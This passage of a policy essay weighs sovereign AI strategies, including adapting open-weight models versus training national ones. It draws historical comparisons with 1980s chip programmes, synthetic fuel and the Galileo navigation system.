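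Whether it makes sense to train a model from scratch can change, as it did in Singapore. The SEA-LION team trained its first small models from scratch in 2023, partly to learn how and partly because the licence of the first Llama model barred commercial use. When Meta and others released models with looser licences, the team switched to adapting them. It later reduced its main model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion after users in the region said that smaller models were easier to afford. Switzerland, by contrast, already had a public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips, and the Apertus team wanted to show that developers could build a capable model while respecting data owners' rights.

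Lu and colleagues advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing model, but they also argue for building some models. Skill in training models comes from practice, so a country that never tries accumulates what they call "capability debt" and finds it harder to start later. This is a good reason to pay for small trial runs and a team that can evaluate other people's models. It is a much weaker reason to pay for a national flagship model, which costs far more and needs replacing within a year or two.

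### How far open weights solve the problem

Training a national model is hardest to justify when a good one is free to download, because a ministry with its own copy has much of the protection that governments wanted after the order of June 2026. Many governments have already chosen to adapt an open model. After Llama, the most common base models in the CNAS data are France's Mistral and Google's Gemma, and projects in five countries now use Alibaba's Qwen. But more governments are also training models from scratch. The CNAS index lists 21 such projects, about a third of all model projects and more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS attributes the increase partly to governments' fear that foreign providers will cut them off.

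Running a large open model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten of the chips that SK Telecom used, and handling requests takes more. The Portuguese model, compressed in the same way, fits on a machine with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a national version would add less than $10 million per model, and a programme to test models and train staff would cost tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but many countries that could never fund a frontier developer could afford such sums.

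Licences are a smaller obstacle than they used to be, but a government still has to check their terms. Chavez (2026) found in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that 11 of 50 national language-model projects released their weights with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. A project that adapts someone else's model generally inherits that model's licence terms.

Most developers of open-weight models also don't fully disclose their training data, so a government can test how a model behaves but can't check whose work it was trained on or what its developer filtered out. Apertus is more transparent about its training data, which might justify its use by a court or a national archive even if other models are stronger.

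Open models also lag behind closed ones in ability. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that frontier capabilities usually become widely available in less than a year, but the results for Kimi K3, an open model, suggest that the gap is still wide in at least one important area. Woodward and Rogoyski describe joint tests in which the British and American governments' AI evaluation bodies asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could do less with them. A country that relies on open models for cyber defence would still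 be at a disadvantage, but the tests provide little evidence about translation or answering questions about benefits.

Access to new open models is less secure than access to those already downloaded. Chavez reports that, after safety reviews, Meta considered its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has hinted at a more closed approach for Qwen. If both companies stopped releasing weights, projects built on Llama or Qwen could keep using their current models but would need another base for their next version. Google, Mistral and Moonshot might fill the gap, at least for a while.

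Governments could also restrict the supply of open models. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open models, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case in Washington the same week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. An American ban wouldn't remove a model already on a ministry's computers in Lisbon or Bangkok, but it could cause trouble for a foreign supplier that also works for the US government.

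Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, rather than relying on a download site to stay available. This is an inexpensive way to prepare for a sudden cut-off, but it offers little protection against a long one. The stored model would fall further behind each year, and a country would eventually need people who could improve it or train a successor. Countries can share the cost of keeping such a team, as the EU is trying to do with its OpenEuroLLM project.

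## How far the 1980s debate over techno-nationalism applies to AI

Joint projects like OpenEuroLLM have precedents in the 1970s and 1980s, when Japan and the United States each paid rival chip companies to do research together. Those projects were part of a wider debate over whether countries should guard or share their technology. Techno-nationalism is the view that a country's strength depends on its control of key technologies, and that the state should promote them. Techno-globalism is the view that technology advances best through open international trade, investment and research.

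### The two positions and their critics

In October 1986, the Japanese company Fujitsu announced it was buying Fairchild, a celebrated American chipmaker. Malcolm Baldrige, the US commerce secretary, publicly opposed the sale, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, and Fujitsu withdrew. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, an oil-services group with French roots, so Japanese ownership seems to have worried Washington more than foreign ownership in general.

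The political economist Robert Reich, later US labor secretary, popularised the word "techno-nationalism" in a 1987 essay in *The Atlantic*, which criticised efforts to stop foreigners from exploiting American inventions. *The Quiet Path to Technological Preeminence* (Reich, 1989) argued that Washington relied too much on ambitious research projects and should instead help companies commercialise new technology wherever it came from. BCG now similarly advises governments to fund the use of AI across the economy.

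In *The Perils Of Techno-Globalism*, Tonelson attacked both Reich's position and the futurists who expected rapid technological change to favour small, agile firms over large institutions. The futurists' prediction does not seem to hold for AI, because the leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

In *Techno-nationalism and techno-globalism*, Ostry and Nelson (1995) described how the two tendencies conflict. Governments believed that long-term wealth depended on superior technology, so they helped the companies they thought likely to succeed. But those companies needed foreign customers to recover the cost of developing their products, and a subsidy war could close foreign markets to them. Ostry and Nelson also doubted that a country with its own high-tech industries would necessarily grow faster or have lower unemployment. AI companies could similarly lose access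 to foreign markets if many governments reserve public contracts for national suppliers. A French developer, for example, would then find it harder to sell in India or Brazil.

In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton (2008) argues that both views misdescribe how countries use technology. He points out that nations get more new technology from abroad than they invent themselves. Of 75 major technologies in use in the Soviet Union, five were of Soviet origin and ten of joint Soviet origin. Critics treated this as a failure, but Edgerton suspects that the proportions were similar in most countries. By that standard, a national data centre full of foreign chips is not unusual.

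Edgerton also finds no clear link between how much a country invents and how fast it grows. Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research and development. This suggests that a country can prosper from AI it didn't invent. It doesn't show that research is useless, because poorer countries tend to grow faster anyway, as Edgerton notes. Peacetime growth figures also can't show how well a country would cope if a foreign supplier withdrew.

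Techno-globalists have also forecast poorly. Henry Ford predicted in the 1920s that aeroplanes, radio and film would lead to a "United States of the World". Trade shrank in the following decade, and the main aircraft industries sold about three-quarters of their peacetime output to armed forces. So although AI's supply chain is international, governments may not keep it open.

### Three government programmes

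People who favour state support for technology often cite Japan's VLSI project. VLSI, or "very large-scale integration", means putting a very large number of components on one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi and Toshiba sent researchers to a joint laboratory. According to *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the laboratory worked only on fundamental technology so that competitors could cooperate without revealing their secrets. Smaller groups of firms did more applied work elsewhere.

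The Fifth Generation project was a bid for leadership in AI itself. From 1982, the Japanese government funded computers designed to draw logical conclusions from stored facts, using many processors at once. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the result a disastrous failure. The project produced a working machine in 1988, but few people wanted it, even when the government gave the software away.

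In the United States, 14 leading chip producers formed SEMATECH in 1987 because they were losing market share.

| Programme | Aim | Cost | Result | Competing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project, Japan, 1976–79 | Technology for the next generation of chips | 110 billion yen in one account, about 70 billion in others | Japanese firms led the memory-chip market in the 1980s | Joint research, or the firms' manufacturing skill and access to American technology |
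| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | Computers built for AI | About $400 million | Working machines with few users | A poor choice of design, or rapid progress in ordinary processors |
| SEMATECH, United States, from 1987 | Recovery of the American chip industry | $100 million a year in federal subsidies, plus the firms' contributions | A slight rebound in American market share | The consortium, or a cheaper dollar, trade agreements and the declining importance of memory chips |

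The higher figure for the VLSI project comes from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Under the lower figure, the government paid about 40% and the companies paid the rest. In its history of the joint laboratory, the museum calls the project highly successful, but Japanese chipmakers' success in the market had other causes too. They worked closely with their equipment suppliers to reduce defects, and the government had spent years obtaining American technology for them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that tax support for Japanese high-tech firms was modest. The American tax credit for research was more than twice as large as the Japanese one in absolute terms, and 45% larger as a share of research spending. This comparison leaves out direct grants, which were the main public contribution to the VLSI project.

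Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, ran a more careful statistical test of SEMATECH, using company accounts to compare its members with other American chip firms. They considered two ways the consortium might have worked. It might have committed members to more of the research that also benefits competitors, which companies tend to neglect. Or it might have let members share results and stop repeating each other's experiments, in which case their total research spending should have fallen.

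Irwin and Klenow estimated that spending fell by roughly $300 million a year, which fits the second explanation. SEMATECH may still have succeeded, since its members may have learned as much for less money. But companies that save money by sharing research have a good reason to pay for it themselves, and SEMATECH continued without federal money after 1996. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, Irwin and Klenow thought the dollar, the trade agreements and the shift away from memory chips mattered more to the recovery than the consortium did.

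The estimate depends on how well the other firms' spending indicates what members would have spent without SEMATECH. Another study, described in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), examined completed SEMATECH projects but didn't try to measure the effect on companies' own research spending or the return to society, so it can't establish whether the public money was well spent.

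### How AI differs from memory chips

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares the 1980s directly with AI in *How America Outcompeted Japan* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). He argues that the United States pulled ahead by 1995 through open competition and flexible supply chains, and that it should respond to China the same way rather than through tariffs and deals with individual companies. The American record was more mixed than this, since Washington also paid for SEMATECH and imposed trade sanctions on Japan in 1987. Frey's essay also concerns two very large economies, so any lessons for Portugal or Thailand have to be inferred. Most of the differences from the 1980s suggest that a national AI programme would be harder than the VLSI project was.

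Japan's chip firms were already strong competitors when the VLSI project began, so the government could speed up an industry that knew how to make and sell chips. South Korea is in a somewhat similar position in AI because it has several large technology companies. Many other countries have no developer near the frontier, so a joint laboratory like Japan's could do little there.

Japan also had a large home market, which gave it bargaining power. Frey recounts how a senior official threatened to block IBM's business in Japan unless it licensed its technology to local companies for a royalty of at most 5%. IBM agreed. The EU or India might be able to bargain this way with an American AI company, but most countries are too small for the threat to matter much.

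Learning through production is another obstacle. A chip factory improves as its engineers make more chips and learn why some fail. AI developers also learn by training models and watching how people use them, so Lu and colleagues' warning about "capability debt" has a historical basis. But developers will learn much less from a national model that few people use than from a popular one.

Progress in AI is also harder to predict than progress in memory chips was. Chip makers knew fairly well that the next generation would need more storage on each chip at a lower cost. The Fifth Generation planners committed to one kind of machine for ten years, and computing developed in a different direction. Their experience is probably the better warning for a government that wants to fund a single national model for a decade. It is a weaker argument against buying ordinary computing capacity, which researchers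 can use for whichever method works.

AI also needs much more capital than the technologies of the 1980s did. The Fifth Generation project cost $400 million over ten years, or more than $1 billion in today's money, which is far less than OpenAI spends on research computing in a single year. Governments in the 1980s could match a leading company's research budget more easily than most can now.

The one big difference from the 1980s that helps latecomers is that they can copy some AI models. A country that fell behind in memory chips in 1985 couldn't copy a Japanese factory, but today it can download an open-weight model and adapt it. This makes the techno-nationalist case weaker for models than it was for chips. It doesn't help a country obtain chips, which are still as hard to copy as ever.

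Even a successful programme can lose its value when the industry changes. Japan was strongest in memory chips, but other products became the most profitable part of the chip business. From the mid-1990s, Japan set up many more chip consortia to regain its leadership.

### The case for relying on other countries

Techno-globalists would object to most sovereign AI projects, even well-run ones, because all countries can have better technology for the same money if each specialises in what it does best and buys the rest. If twenty governments train similar 70-billion-parameter models, they pay for much of the same work twenty times, whereas one well-funded open model could serve them all.

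Edgerton raises a difficulty about public research in general that applies here. Economists justify state funding by arguing that private firms underinvest in research because others can use the results for free. But other countries can also use the results for free, so each government is also tempted to let someone else pay. This seems to be a reason for governments to agree on shared projects, and it also helps explain why they so often prefer national ones.

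East Asia provides some support for openness. Nakayama argues that Asia's newly industrialising economies, and later China, narrowed the technology gap by working in a techno-globalist way from the 1960s onwards. But the label fits imperfectly, at least for Japan, which was open to foreign technology but also put strong pressure on foreign companies to share it. This suggests that a country can borrow heavily and still pursue national aims.

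Techno-globalists can also point out that the two AI superpowers depend on others. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, note that the United States obtains critical minerals for chip production from abroad and China relies on American semiconductor technology. They work for the consulting firm Accenture but write in a personal capacity. Their paper includes a simple model in which a government chooses how open to be, on a scale from 0 (autarky) to 1 (highly networked). Openness brings benefits that grow more and more slowly, while the cost of exposure rises in a straight line. When the best level of openness, O, lies between the two extremes, their equations give

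O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the harm from exposure, and λ is how much the government minds that risk. If λ or p doubles, the first term halves and the government should become less open.

The model has no realistic numbers, so a country can't use it to decide what to do. It also assumes that spending on domestic capacity leaves the cost of exposure unchanged. A modest investment in sovereignty, such as a tested backup AI model for a ministry, can make it safer to buy foreign technology because the ministry would lose less in a cut-off. That should lower p, and the same formula would then favour more openness.

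The US government makes its own version of the globalist case. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. On this view, a country is sovereign if it can use the best available technology for its own purposes, and the best is usually American. That is sensible advice for a business that wants a good product, but it leaves out the part of technological sovereignty that means not needing another state's permission to use a technology. The United States withheld that permission even from its allies in June 2026.

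### When dependence becomes a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the strongest reply to techno-globalism in 2019. They argued, as Tran summarises it, that actors at the centre of global networks can use unequal relationships as leverage, which Farrell and Newman called "weaponised interdependence". A state with legal power over a network's central companies can collect information that passes through them (the panopticon effect) and cut others off (the chokepoint effect). Their examples include Swift, the Belgium-based messaging network for banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

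In AI, the CLOUD Act raises the first kind of worry and the June order raises the second. Farrell and Newman's argument also explains why a small country can take little comfort from US dependence on foreign inputs. Washington has to take account of the Netherlands because of ASML and of China because of its rare earths, but it doesn't depend on Portugal for anything comparable in AI. A country may therefore gain more influence from one component that others can't easily replace than from a second-rate copy of the whole AI stack, though very few countries have such a component.

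The history of synthetic fuel shows that an uncompetitive substitute can be useful in an emergency. Edgerton describes how several governments paid for plants that made petrol from coal, although this petrol could never compete on world markets. Nazi Germany was making 25.5 million barrels a year by 1944, including much-needed aviation fuel, and South Africa later made about twice as much. South Africa expanded production after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and again after Iran cut off supplies in 1979. Edgerton judges that this fuel kept the Luftwaffe flying and sustained apartheid. Spain's plant, by contrast, ran for only ten years after a very expensive research programme.

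A national AI model could similarly be worth having even if nobody would choose it in normal times. But an economy must keep replacing the fuel it burns, whereas it can keep using a model it has stored. Petrol made from coal also works as well as any other petrol, while a weaker model isn't good enough for every job. An embargo on AI would therefore probably do less damage than an oil embargo at first, with the damage growing as the stored models and chips aged.

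Satellite navigation is a closer comparison because it involves allies. The US military controls GPS and deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. The EU decided to build its own system, Galileo, despite American objections. Galileo began offering services in December 2016. By then, Europe had spent more than €10 billion on a service that GPS already provided for free.

The duplication has been useful because each system can back up the other. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most people with compatible phones could still use GPS. Receivers that use both systems are also more accurate in many places than those that use one. Galileo was expensive, but it gives Europe a working alternative if the United States restricts GPS.

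AI differs from satellite navigation in ways that affect the cost. A satellite can serve any number of receivers at no extra expense, but every additional question to an AI model takes some computing. Galileo's purpose has hardly changed in twenty years, so its satellites stay useful until they wear out, while a national model may look outdated within two years. Europe also had to build its own satellites or go on depending on GPS, whereas it can download a good AI model. The nearest equivalent to Galileo in AI would therefore be a shared reserve of European computing that could run whatever open models were available. Europe would have to keep replacing the chips in that reserve, and most of them would still be American.
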